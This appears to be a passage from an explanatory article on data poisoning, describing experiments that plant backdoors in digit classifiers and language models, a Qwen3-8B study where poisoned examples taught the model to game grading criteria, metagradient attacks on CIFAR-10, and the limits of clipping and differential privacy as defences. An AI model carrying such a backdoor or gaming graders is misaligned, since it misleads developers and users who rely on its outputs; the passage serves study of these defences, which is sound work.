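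The effect also occurs outside language models. To train a small classifier of handwritten digits, Clarke and colleagues labelled 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 and put a white patch in one corner of each. The network then classified 9.8% of patched images of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

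Mixing in clean examples can also strengthen more worrying behaviour. In another experiment, the poisoned examples paired instructions to game the grading criteria with answers that did so. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given the same instructions. Replacing 80% of the examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears in the full training mixture.

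Uniform stability allows for such combinations, because its worst case also covers the examples that the twin datasets share.

### Chosen and random replacements

An attacker can also try to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs. Engstrom and colleagues did this to an image classifier by changing 1,000 of its 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They repeatedly retrained the network and used metagradients to adjust the images and labels to raise its loss on separate validation images. Accuracy on new images fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same conditions.

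Each retraining started from new random weights and a new data order, so the attack did not depend on a particular run. It was more effective because the network was designed to respond smoothly to its data. On a standard network, the same images reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

Replacing 1,000 images with randomly chosen ones from the same source would not change the expected accuracy, because the training set would have the same distribution as before. Individual predictions might still change, but these differences would mostly cancel in the average, as they did in Jordan's runs with different seeds. The effects of Engstrom and colleagues' changes to the data do not cancel, because they all push in the same direction.

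Random gibberish is a harsher test because it does not come from the same source. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) used it to corrupt a share of the pretraining tokens of small language models, then measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that depended on the model's size and the length of training.

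If training reaches a minimum and everything varies smoothly, a small corrupted share of the data moves the weights in proportion to its size. Since the loss is flat at the minimum, the damage grows only with the square of the share. With a fixed amount of gibberish, 20 times as much clean data would then reduce the damage 400-fold, or 20-fold if the damage is instead proportional to the share.

The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues also contain random gibberish, but it always follows the same trigger. The backdoor kept working when the dataset was 20 times larger, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues directly tested whether such a pattern matters by removing the names from all their prompts while keeping the same number of poisoned examples. The rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine versions of the experiment, including some where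 it had been above 90%.

Protection against chosen documents is harder to guarantee when there are many of them. Clipping limits how far each document can move the weights in one step, but these limits add up across documents. Differential privacy's guarantee also weakens as the number of documents grows. If ε = 2 for one document, the guarantee for 250 documents is only that they change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, which rules out nothing in practice.
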